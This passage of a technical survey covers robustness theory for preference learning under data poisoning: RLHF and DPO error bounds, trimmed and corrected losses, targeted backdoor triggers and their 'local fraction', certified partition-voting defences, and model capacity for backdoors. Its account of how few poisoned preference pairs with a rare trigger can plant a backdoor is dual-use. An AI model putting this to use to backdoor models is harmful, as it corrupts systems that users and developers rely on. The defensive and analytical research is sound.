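At the true weights, the loss gradients from honest labels cancel on average. Reversing one label changes that pair's gradient by at most the length of z, which Zhou and colleagues take to be at most 1. An attacker who reverses a fraction ε of the labels can thus change the average gradient by at most ε. The weights then move until the gradients from the honest labels offset this change. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which has a minimum set by γ and ξ.

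The first, γ, reflects how certain preferences are. If raters prefer a response with probability p, the curvature of the logistic loss at that reward gap is p(1 − p). It is largest at an even split, where it equals 1/4, and shrinks as the preference becomes more one-sided. If no reward gap exceeds B, it is at least

γ = 1 / (2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

The bounds contain 1/γ, which is about 5 for B = 1, 22 for B = 3 and 22,000 for B = 10.

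The second, ξ, measures coverage. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance (the average of zzᵀ over the data), which is the mean squared size of z along the direction in which the compared responses differ least. For example, if paired responses never differ in length, the labels contain no information about how raters value length, and ξ is zero. Uniform coverage is the assumption that ξ is positive.

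Dividing the pull by the curvature gives Zhou and colleagues' bound under uniform coverage. Up to constants, the error in the weights is at most

ε/(γξ) + 1/(γξ√n),

and the policy's shortfall has the same order. The second term is sampling error, while the first is an error floor if the attacker holds a fixed fraction of the pairs.

Without uniform coverage, the weights may be undetermined in some directions, so Zhou and colleagues measure the error with less weight on directions that the data rarely cover. Their bound becomes

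√ε/γ + √(d/n)/γ.

The square root appears because the proof now uses the root mean square of the label changes instead of their mean. If 1% of labels change by 1, the mean change is 0.01 but the root mean square is 0.1.

These bounds hold for ordinary maximum likelihood without filtering, even when a strong attacker chooses which labels to change. But the attacker can't change the responses, and so can't introduce the extreme feature values that ruined the logistic fit in Croux and colleagues' analysis.

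For a fixed poison count k, the general bound gives a squared error of order (k + d)/(γ²n). Up to about d bad labels therefore leave the order of the error unchanged, and the effect of any fixed number vanishes as n grows. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) proves a bound of the same form for a reward model that stores a separate score for every prompt and response. Its method, R³M, adds an adjustable offset to each pair's reward gap and penalises large offsets. A label that strongly contradicts the reward model gets a large offset, so the scores don't have to change to fit it.

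However, the dilution in that theorem doesn't come from the offsets. Bukharin and colleagues fix the penalty at 1/n per unit of offset. Each pair contributes 1/n of the average loss, and the slope of its loss is always below 1, so a nonzero offset adds more to the penalty than it removes from the average loss. All the offsets therefore stay at zero, and the method is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) also models corruption with a separate noise term for each pair.

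### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

Uniform coverage is a demanding assumption, because responses in a real dataset rarely vary in every direction. A weaker condition uses the relative condition number κ. In each direction in feature space, the target policy's responses differ from a reference policy's by some amount, and the responses in the dataset differ from each other by some amount. κ is the largest ratio of the first amount to the second across all directions. It is small if the data cover the directions in which the two policies' responses differ, even if they miss others.

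This condition is enough for RLHF if the developer is pessimistic, which means keeping every weight vector that is reasonably consistent with the labels and choosing the policy whose worst-case advantage over the reference policy is greatest. Pessimism makes a response less attractive if it looks excellent only because few pairs include it, since some of the remaining weight vectors give it a low reward. Zhou and colleagues bound the shortfall of such a policy by their general error bound multiplied by √(dκ).

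Standard DPO has no such step. Its bound involves the largest κ over all the policies it could have learned, which is often much bigger, so its guarantee can be much weaker than that of pessimistic RLHF on the same data. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Song and others that standard DPO needs this broader coverage.

### Trimming unlikely pairs

Maximum likelihood is not enough when an attacker can also rewrite responses. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) calls its setting Huber contamination, but its attacker inspects the dataset and then rewrites up to εn pairs, including the labels and features, which is strong contamination. The paper proposes a method for this setting under uniform coverage.

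1. Split the data at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the covariance of the feature differences with a method that outliers can't distort.
3. Rescale the features in the second part so that they vary about equally in every direction, and filter out pairs that still look extreme.
4. Fit the reward weights by trimmed maximum likelihood. Starting from a first guess, keep the fraction 1 − ε of pairs whose labels are most probable under the current weights, refit the weights to those pairs, and repeat until the likelihood improves by less than ε².
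5. Pass the fitted reward and the third part of the data to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that itself tolerates corruption.

Step 4 requires the developer to know ε, or at least an upper bound on it. It also discards the comparisons whose labels are least likely under the current model, and these may not be the poisoned ones. At a reward gap of 3, honest raters choose the lower-reward response about 5% of the time, so a 1% trim may remove only honest labels. When two responses are nearly tied, a flipped label is about as likely as the original, so the trim keeps it. The proof bounds the combined effect of both kinds of mistake.

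When coverage is weaker, Mandal and colleagues keep the trimmed fit but replace step 5 with a pessimistic search over all rewards that fit the labels almost as well, which changes the rate. The table gives their three rates for single responses, omitting constants that depend on the reward range. The last column shows how much the contamination term shrinks when ε falls from 1% to 0.01%, as happens when an attacker controls 100 pairs and the dataset grows from 10,000 pairs to a million.

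| Coverage condition | Bound on the shortfall | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage ξ | √d · ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ | about 40-fold |
| Relative condition number κ | d√(κε) + d^(3/4)(κε)^(1/4) | about 3-fold for small ε |
| Condition number κ and generalised coverage ratio ν | ν d^(3/2) √ε | 10-fold |

The exponent 1 − o(1) in the first row means that the dependence on ε is slightly slower than proportional. The precise dependence is ε · e^√log(1/ε), which is 8.6 times ε when ε = 1%.

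In the second row, the fourth root comes from the way the algorithm searches for a pessimistic reward. The search calls an existing robust algorithm that returns how good the best policy is under a given reward, but not how that value changes with the reward, so it has to estimate the slope from noisy trials. The third row uses a new algorithm from Mandal and colleagues that also returns the slope. This algorithm also requires that the target policy's average features not lie in directions the data barely cover, and ν measures how well the data meet this condition.

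All three rates assume datasets so large that contamination dominates. For smaller datasets, most of the results add a sampling error term of order 1/√n. That term falls tenfold in the example, so under the second row's rate, a fixed number of bad pairs could matter more, relative to sampling error, as the dataset grows. Zhou and colleagues obtain a rate of √ε under the same kind of coverage, but only against corrupted labels.

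### A reversed inequality

Zhou and colleagues found an error in the 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' uniform-coverage proof, which used 1/4 as the minimum curvature of the logistic loss when 1/4 is the maximum. Correcting the error adds a factor of 1/γ to the original theorem.

The July 2026 revision reverses the inequality and adds a factor e^(2L), where L is the maximum length of the features. This answers the objection if no reward gap exceeds L, which the new argument assumes. But in the single-response case, the algorithm searches over weight vectors of length up to √d, which allow gaps of up to L√d. With L = 1 and d = 100, the gap could be 10, and the safe factor would be e^10 (about 22,000) instead of e² (about 7).

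A second problem with the revised proof is that its last line contains a term of order ε/ξ², while the theorem has ε/ξ. The two differ by a factor of 1/ξ, which is large when the data cover some direction thinly (100 at ξ = 0.01). Neither problem affects the dependence on ε, but the revision doesn't fully establish the stated dependence on coverage and dimension.

### Correcting labels for random flips

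Random flips do less damage, but they still bias ordinary DPO. If 20% of labels flip at random, a response that honest raters prefer 95% of the time wins only 77% of the recorded comparisons. DPO then learns a reward gap of 1.2 instead of the true gap of 3, and more data only brings the estimate closer to 1.2.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a remedy called rDPO in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). They changed the loss so that its average over random flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. Zhou and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing each label y, which is 0 or 1, with

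(y − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the known flip rate. It is the same correction that recovers a true vote share from a noisy one. At ρ = 20%, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. If the clean label was 1, the corrected label averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1.

The error of rDPO therefore vanishes as n grows. Chowdhury and his co-authors proved that it falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for log-linear policies, and Zhou and colleagues improved this to n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at the first rate and four times as much at the second.

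Under strong contamination, the bound for rDPO has an additional term of order √ε/γ that doesn't depend on n. Suppose an attacker who controls 1% of the labels reverses every label on one topic, where honest raters choose the better response 73.1% of the time. The data then show the better response chosen only 26.9% of the time. Correcting for a 1% flip rate lowers this to 26.4%, slightly further from the true share, because the formula assumes that flips are spread evenly. Yang and colleagues designed their DPO variants for attackers who choose which labels to flip.

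rDPO's correction can even amplify an attack. Some systems deliberately flip labels at a known rate ρ so that no record reveals what a particular rater thinks. If an attacker changes labels after this step, rDPO magnifies the changes along with the honest signal, and Zhou and colleagues' contamination term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ). The factor is 1.7 at a 20% flip rate and 5 at 40%. If the attacker acts first, the deliberate flips weaken the attacker's changes as much as the honest signal, and the extra factor disappears. Zhou and colleagues believe this difference is real, at least under uniform coverage, but they have proved it only for their upper bounds.

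### A loss that limits each label

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces DPO's logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, with the squared difference (p − y)², which cannot exceed 1. Here p is the probability that the model gives to one response being preferred, and y is the recorded label. The next table compares the two losses when a label contradicts the model. The slope measures how strongly the label pulls on the reward gap.

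| Model's reward gap | Logarithmic loss | Its slope | Square loss | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

Under the logarithmic loss, a wrong label has more influence on training the more confident the model is in the correct preference. Under the square loss, that influence peaks when the reward gap between the two responses is about 0.7 and then declines, so a few badly wrong labels can't greatly weaken a preference that many other pairs support. Correct labels also lose influence this way when they contradict a preference the model has already learned from poisoned data.

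The square loss doesn't remove the error floor. If every pair compares the same two responses, both losses are minimized when p equals the recorded share of votes, so an attacker shifts both estimates of p by the same amount. The estimates can differ only when pairs share parameters and a single fit can't match the recorded share for every pair.

The χ in SquareχPO refers to an extra penalty from an earlier method, χPO. The penalty discourages the policy from giving a response far more probability than the starting model does. This adds the pessimism that DPO lacks, so the data need to cover only one good target policy.

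The main theorem covers general classes of policy, including neural networks, under Huber contamination of the labels. Let R be the highest possible reward, V the largest reward gap that any policy in the class implies, and |Π| the number of policies in the class. Let C be the average, over the target policy's responses, of the ratio between their probability under that policy and under the starting model. With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most of order

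e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C · (√(log|Π| / n) + √ε).

The theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains the best policy for the penalised objective. Zhou, Wu and colleagues treat the class as finite for simplicity, and for a linear reward log|Π| becomes roughly d. A richer class requires more data but doesn't directly raise the contamination term. For a fixed poison count k, that term falls as √(k/n), the same rate in n as the sampling error.

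The guarantee is still loose at realistic values. With R = V = 1 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, the contamination term is 0.74√C. If the target policy avoids the worse half of the starting model's responses, C is 2 and the term is 1.05, more than the largest possible shortfall of 1. The paper conjectures that √ε could be improved to ε. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) describes the earlier guarantees under Huber contamination as strictly suboptimal and improves on them with a sharper analysis of the square loss.

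### What the bounds imply about dimension

In the linear theorems, dimension enters through ξ. If z has length at most 1, the eigenvalues of its covariance add up to at most 1. There are d of them, so the smallest can't exceed 1/d, and the contamination term under uniform coverage satisfies

ε/(γξ) ≥ εd/γ.

For ε = 1%, d = 100 and B = 1, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 100 × 5.09, or about 5.1. Rewards between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the bound exceeds any possible shortfall. Features of length 1 can differ by up to 2, but redoing the calculation with that limit still gives 4.8. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this term, since it doesn't contain n.

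The table compares the uniform-coverage term at its best, with ξ = 1/d, to the general term √(dκε)/γ with κ = 1. Both omit the theorems' constants, and any value above 2 is uninformative.

| Features (d) | Uniform, ε = 1% | General, ε = 1% | Uniform, ε = 0.01% | General, ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 16 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

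Language models have many more features than this. With 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, the uniform-coverage bound is informative only if the attacker controls less than about one pair in 10,000. If the attacker instead controls a fixed 100 pairs, the bound becomes informative once the dataset has about a million pairs, and doubling the number of features doubles the data required. Mandal and colleagues' theorem has a stricter limit of the same kind. It requires ξ ≥ 5ε, so with feature differences of length at most 1 it applies only if ε is at most 1/(5d), or 0.2% for d = 100.

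These results are upper bounds on the harm, so they do not prove that an attacker can do such damage. A bound that exceeds the largest possible shortfall is not useful. The factor d also does not show that wider models are easier to poison. Their features may cover the relevant differences between responses better, or a few directions may account for nearly everything that raters care about.

Proving harm requires lower bounds, and the best known ones come from reinforcement learning on recorded rewards. Zhou and colleagues cite a lower bound of order dε from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They argue that it carries over to preferences, because comparisons are at least as hard to learn from as rewards and the attack in the proof corrupts only rewards. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) adapts the result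 to a total amount of corruption ζ, which corresponds to the poison count k. In the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall of smaller order than dζ/n, even if it knows ζ, and the paper's algorithm nearly matches this bound. The damage therefore grows with the dimension d in some problems, but the damage from a fixed amount of corruption still shrinks as 1/n.

Other parts of the bounds lack such support. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor 1/ξ is unavoidable, because at ξ = 1/d their bound matches the known dε apart from 1/γ. They note that 1/γ appears in nearly all earlier upper bounds, but they offer no matching lower bound under corruption. Without uniform coverage, their upper bound grows as √ε while the lower bound they cite grows only as ε, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

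The effect of corruption depends heavily on the problem, as two small examples with ε = 1%, d = 100 and a reward gap of 1 show. In the first, prompts fall into 100 equally common topics, and raters have a preference on only one. A strong attacker can reverse every label on that topic, and the policy then gives the worse answer there. This affects only 1% of prompts, so the average shortfall in reward is 0.01.

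In the second example, one prompt has 100 possible responses, of which honest raters consider 99 equally good and one worse by 1. The worse response appears in 2% of the pairs and normally wins 27% of its comparisons. The attacker reverses half of these comparisons, all of them losses, which raises the response's win rate to 77%. A policy that maximises the fitted reward will then give this response every time, so the average shortfall is 1. In both examples, more honest pairs would dilute the poison only if they involved the topic or response under attack.

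## Theory of targeted attacks as datasets grow

A guarantee on average error limits total harm across all inputs but allows that harm to be concentrated on a few of them. If one request in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, failing on all of those requests raises a model's error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues exploited this gap in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 126 poisoned images, they raised the error on one group of similar photographs to 74%, while accuracy on the rest stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data. Levine and Feizi distinguished two kinds of guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020): distributional guarantees, which concern average accuracy, and pointwise guarantees, which hold for one particular input. The bounds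 for reward models and DPO are distributional because they limit the average loss of reward.

### The local fraction

Suppose an attacker adds k poisoned pairs that contain a trigger, and m clean pairs happen to contain it too. The attacker's share of the pairs with the trigger, the local fraction, is

k / (k + m).

If the model learns how to treat triggered prompts only from these pairs, the thresholds for reversing a majority apply to the local fraction instead of the overall share ε.

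If the trigger occurs naturally in a share q of the n clean pairs, then m = qn and the local fraction is k/(k + qn). For an invented word, q is zero, so the local fraction is 1 at every n. For any larger q, the local fraction falls as clean data are added, so scaling dilutes the poison. The table shows both cases for 250 poisoned pairs.

| Clean pairs (n) | Poisoned share of all pairs | Local fraction, q = 0 | Local fraction, q = 0.001% | Local fraction, q = 0.1% |
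|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 100% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 100% | 99.6% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 100% | 96% | 20% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 100% | 71% | 2.4% |

If honest raters choose the better response 73.1% of the time, an attacker who adds votes reverses the majority once about 32% of the pairs containing the trigger are poisoned. With 250 poisoned pairs, the attack works if fewer than about 540 clean pairs contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in 0.1% of clean pairs (q = 0.1%), the attack works until the dataset reaches about 540,000 clean pairs. At q = 0.001%, it works until about 54 million, so a very rare trigger may behave like an invented one in any dataset a developer is likely to collect.

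The attacker needs 0.46qn poisoned pairs, which is 462 for a million clean pairs at q = 0.1% and 4,620 for ten million. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for label flips, where q is instead the natural share of the group being attacked. If a learner gives every member of the group the group's most common label, an attacker who can flip 2qn labels will almost certainly make it misclassify the group. This number grows in proportion to the dataset. It is more than the attacker needs, because the group has only about qn members and flipping just over half of their labels is enough.

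The local fraction reconciles the theory of the error floor with the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues measured. With k fixed, the damage to ordinary prompts fades as n grows because k/n goes to zero, while the local fraction for a novel trigger stays at 1. Zhou and colleagues' bound under uniform coverage is consistent with this. If one feature differs between the two responses only when the prompt contains the trigger, the coverage ξ can't exceed q. The contamination term ε/(γξ) is then at least k/(γqn), which equals (k/m)/γ. At q = 0 the uniform-coverage assumption fails, so the bound gives no guarantee.

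### How far the learner generalises

All this assumes that the model learns nothing about triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Gupta and colleagues call a learner δ-local if its predictions for any single input are within total variation distance δ of its predictions for that input's whole group. Their theorem covers only δ = 0, where the group's own labels fully determine the predictions, but they expect similar behaviour when δ is small. Jagielski and colleagues give nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, as an example of learners that make local decisions.

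A language model has usually seen many similar requests without the trigger. If it treated the trigger as a meaningless extra word, every clean pair would dilute the poison, and the local fraction would be no higher than the overall share. Real models presumably fall somewhere between this case and treating triggered requests as entirely separate. As a rough model, suppose each clean pair without the trigger counts as a small fraction s of a pair that has it. With k poisoned pairs and n clean ones, the local fraction for a novel trigger is then k/(k + sn), so for a fixed k, dilution eventually returns if s is above zero. But if s is one millionth, ten million clean pairs count as only ten triggered ones, against 250 poisoned pairs. Finding that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned pairs across the dataset sizes tested is therefore evidence that s is tiny, but it can't show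 that s is zero.

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that models learn narrow rules. After learning to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, the models still mostly refused when a similar phrase replaced it. The design of these experiments may also have limited dilution. For every poisoned example, the training data contained one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The experiments varied the amount of clean data by changing the number of harmless instructions, which carry little information about how to treat a harmful request. Adding more refusals would have been a harder test for the attack.

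### How many examples a trigger rule needs

The number of poisoned examples matters as well as the local fraction, because the model has to learn which inputs should set off the behaviour, and some rules take more examples to learn than others. If only the local fraction mattered, a single poisoned pair would be enough for a novel trigger. But in *SilentCall* (2026), which tests backdoors in models that call software tools, none took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data.

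Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can learn a backdoor's trigger rule as well as the attacker's model does, given as many labelled examples from the same distribution. The attacker's training procedure takes examples with and without the trigger and produces a model that treats the two differently. Anyone can then classify a new input by checking whether the model misbehaves on it, so the procedure is itself a learning algorithm for the trigger rule, and the defender can run it too. It follows that poisoned labels can't plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. Kaneko extended the argument to poisoned preference pairs by treating the whole pipeline, from the pairs through the reward model to the policy, as one training procedure.

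The main experiment used four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and triggers that fired only if an input contained every string in a set of one to ten. The attacker fine-tuned a model to print a fixed phrase on triggered inputs. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. Each side received between 30 and 10,000 examples, in steps of roughly a factor of three, and Kaneko recorded the smallest number that brought the error down to 5%. Both numbers rose as the set of strings grew. At every set size, the defender's median over five runs was either equal to the attacker's or one step higher, a difference of about threefold.

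In another experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers and the rule was secret. When the rule depended on a single position, the attacker's models reached 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 trigger examples, and the defender's reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, accuracy stayed near 50% for both sides' models, which is chance level. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

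A defender rarely has a collection of labelled triggers, so Kaneko also tried a more realistic defence, using an existing search method to find likely triggers and labelling them from the poisoned model's behaviour. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings and needed about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. All these experiments used example answers, not preference pairs.

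Kaneko's comparison does not include the size of the remaining clean dataset. This is consistent with near-constant poison counts but doesn't prove them, because the theorem compares the attacker's cost with the defender's without calculating either.

### The lethal dose conjecture

The near-constant counts come from ordinary training, in which one model learns from all the data. A more careful method might tolerate more poison as the dataset grows. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit for every possible method. If the best available learner needs at least n₀ clean examples to reliably get a particular input right, they conjecture that no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n₀ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

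Wang and colleagues' intuition is that when N/n₀ examples in a dataset of N are bad, a random sample of n₀ contains about one bad example, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample large enough to learn from. If n₀ is 1,000, the limit is about 0.1% of the dataset at any size, which is about 10 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 and about 10,000 in a dataset of ten million.

A more formal argument, like the one for the error floor, compares two possible worlds. Suppose two clean distributions call for different answers to the input and lie a total variation distance Δ apart. Telling them apart takes at least about 1/Δ examples. To make data from one distribution look like data from the other, an attacker has to change about ΔN of the N examples. A smaller Δ therefore makes the distinction harder to learn and reduces the number of examples an attacker has to change to fake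 it.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several classification problems and left the general statement open. In one of these problems, a learner must memorise the labels of 1,000 unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of 1,000 examples before it is likely to have seen the targeted input. A dataset of N examples contains about N/1,000 copies of that input, and the attacker needs to corrupt only those. The local fraction for that input is then 1, although only 0.1% of the whole dataset is corrupted.

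The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the clean distribution and can remove examples as well as insert them. It also concerns attacks on a known input, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture overestimates attackers who only want to lower overall accuracy. For a novel trigger, n₀ depends on generalisation. No amount of clean data is enough unless the best learner can learn from ordinary prompts to ignore an unknown word. If it can, n₀ is no larger than for the same prompt without the trigger, and the tolerable number of poisoned examples can grow with N.

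### Partitioning the data and voting

Levine and Feizi's defence reaches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their answers by vote. It assigns each example to a part using a fixed function of the example's content, so adding or removing one example affects only one model.

The vote count yields a certificate, a number of changes to the training data that provably cannot alter the answer. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for A and 300 for B, an attacker has to corrupt at least 200 models, and therefore change at least 200 examples. Rewriting an example can count as two changes, because the new version may join a different part. Each certificate applies to the input the models voted on, even if it contains a trigger, and doesn't require knowing which examples are bad. Even a unanimous vote certifies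 at most half as many changes as there are models.

Suppose that a model needs 1,000 examples to be useful and that the vote then splits 75% to 25%. A dataset of 100,000 examples supports 100 models and tolerates about 25 changes, while one of ten million supports 10,000 models and tolerates about 2,500. The tolerated fraction is 0.025% in both cases. This defence will therefore stop an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples once the dataset is large enough, but it may not stop one with a fixed share above 0.025%. Near-constant poison counts are thus a weakness of training a single model on all the data, and are not inevitable as datasets grow.

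### The best possible error

How often can an attacker succeed against the best method? Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, answered this for classification problems in which some available rule is always correct. Their attacker sees the training set and the test input, then replaces up to a fraction ε of the examples. The best achievable error is of order

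dε.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available rules can assign every possible combination of labels. For linear rules, d is roughly the number of features.

The result holds for every dataset of at least 1/ε examples, so more data doesn't reduce the error if ε stays constant. Hanneke and colleagues' method shows why. It splits the data into about 7εn parts, so the attacker can reach at most about one part in seven. With ε = 0.1%, each part has about 143 examples, whether the dataset has ten thousand or ten million. More data therefore adds more classifiers to the vote but doesn't give each one more examples to learn from. If the number of poisoned examples, k, is fixed instead, the error is of order dk/n and approaches zero as n grows. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) had already shown that learning remains possible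 whenever the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset.

Preference labels are noisier than this because honest raters disagree. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that when no rule is perfect, the lowest achievable error exceeds that of the best available rule by order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and 100 poisoned examples, ignoring constants, the two rates compare as follows.

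| Examples (n) | A perfect rule exists: dε | Honest labels conflict: √(dε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A fixed number of poisoned examples still loses its effect, but much more slowly.

The proof considers d coins with unknown biases, each responsible for about n/d of the n recorded tosses. An attacker who knows which coin the learner must predict can make all εn allowed changes to that coin's tosses, which gives a local fraction of about dε. Chornomaz and colleagues note that this argument alone is incomplete because the other coins might reveal something about the target, so they draw each coin's bias independently at random. They also show that, for any learner, there is a single fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order dε at infinitely many dataset sizes, so collecting more data doesn't guarantee that the error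 stays below that level.

Conflicting labels also make deterministic learners easy to attack. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times and the learner always predicts the majority result. The number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so an attacker who knows the next toss can make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time by changing 100 recorded tosses. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this weakness by having the learner choose a rule at random, with higher probability for rules that fit the data better.

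These error rates are averages over inputs from the clean distribution, and the attacker may target any of those inputs. The rates do not cover a trigger that never occurs in that distribution, but a voting certificate still applies to it.

### What voting costs

Each voter is trained on only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified.

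| Task | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

Digits are so easy to learn that thousands of weak models, each trained on 20 examples, can vote accurately together. On CIFAR-10, adding models lowers both accuracy and the certified number, because the individual models become too inaccurate to produce clear majorities.

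Learners that need fewer examples make the trade-off less severe. Wang and colleagues trained the voters on automatically altered copies of their images, which roughly doubled the certified number on CIFAR-10 at similar accuracy. Levine and Feizi achieved much more against attackers who can only flip labels. They learned features from all the images without labels, then trained each of 1,000 models on 50 labeled images, which raised accuracy to 89.0% and the certified number to 392 flips. Preference learning might benefit too, since every voter can start from the same pretrained model, provided nobody poisoned the pretraining data.

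Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied voting to preference data. They split a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into 20 parts and trained a model on each with DPO, repeating this for three base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The 20 models voted on every token. Against one changed pair, plain voting certified the first token of the response for 86% to 95% of test prompts. Against nine changed pairs, it certified 10% to 46%, and an improved voting rule certified 42% to 62%. With only 20 models, plain voting cannot certify a token against many more than nine changes, however many pairs each model trains on.

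Adding models to a voting ensemble makes it slower to answer. For a tool-calling task with 50,000 training examples, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models on 100 examples each. In the median case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But one response took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, and restoring the original speed would require running the models in parallel.

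Voting also helped where the certificates no longer applied. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, enough to reach all 20 parts, with an attack that makes models mention a chosen brand or topic. For the 1-billion-parameter model and the brand Tesla, the attack's success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. Each voter's training data contained roughly the same fraction of poisoned pairs as the single model's, but about a twentieth as many. This drop in success rate would be expected if the number of poisoned pairs matters more than the fraction, although voting also suppresses any output that only a minority of the models produce.

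## Theory of larger models: capacity and learned features

If the contaminated fraction ε stays constant while the model grows, the model gains capacity to learn rules that the clean task doesn't need. It may also learn new internal features, whereas a simpler model can only reweight fixed ones. Researchers have studied how these changes affect backdoors and, separately, average quality. Their theories cover classification, regression or text prediction, but none covers preference pairs.

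### Room for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a model can learn the clean task perfectly and also learn a backdoor. In their simplest case, a linear classifier adds up d weighted features, but only s of them are ever nonzero in clean inputs. The attacker uses one of the other d − s features as the trigger.

For example, a spam filter might give clean messages scores between −5 and 5 and treat a positive score as spam. The trigger sets an unused feature to 10. If the filter puts a weight of −1 on that feature, every triggered message loses 10 points and passes as legitimate. Clean messages don't use that feature, so their scores stay the same and the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on them.

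To plant it, the attacker adds triggered spam with the label "not spam". Manoj and Blum prove that a learner that minimises training error will very probably adopt the backdoor if the number of poisoned examples is at least of order

(V + log(1/δ)) / η.

Here V is the VC dimension of the model class, δ is the probability that the attack fails, and η is the share of triggered inputs that the backdoor may miss. The formula doesn't contain the number of clean examples, so the poisoned fraction can be arbitrarily small. If d exceeds roughly s log s divided by the square of the margin (the distance between clean inputs and the decision boundary), a random direction will work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which features are unused.

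The general condition depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity. This is the number of separate sets of inputs, all irrelevant to the clean task, that a model class can label in every possible way while still labelling the clean data correctly. A backdoor exists if this capacity is at least one for sets of triggered inputs, and no attack of this kind can succeed if it is zero. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once.

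The linear classifier with unused features has a capacity of at least d − s. If the clean data fill a solid convex region, a linear classifier has zero capacity, because any change to its boundary would misclassify some clean inputs. More flexible models can have positive capacity even then. If the true label changes sign s times along an interval and the model class allows d changes, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, which is 4 for d = 10 and s = 2.

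Enlarging a model class can't reduce its capacity, since every function that was available before is still available. But a model that can represent a backdoor won't necessarily learn it from a few examples. For linear classifiers V is about d, so the number of poisoned examples given by the formula increases as the model gets wider. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and for a network with billions of parameters it would be far above the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues measured.

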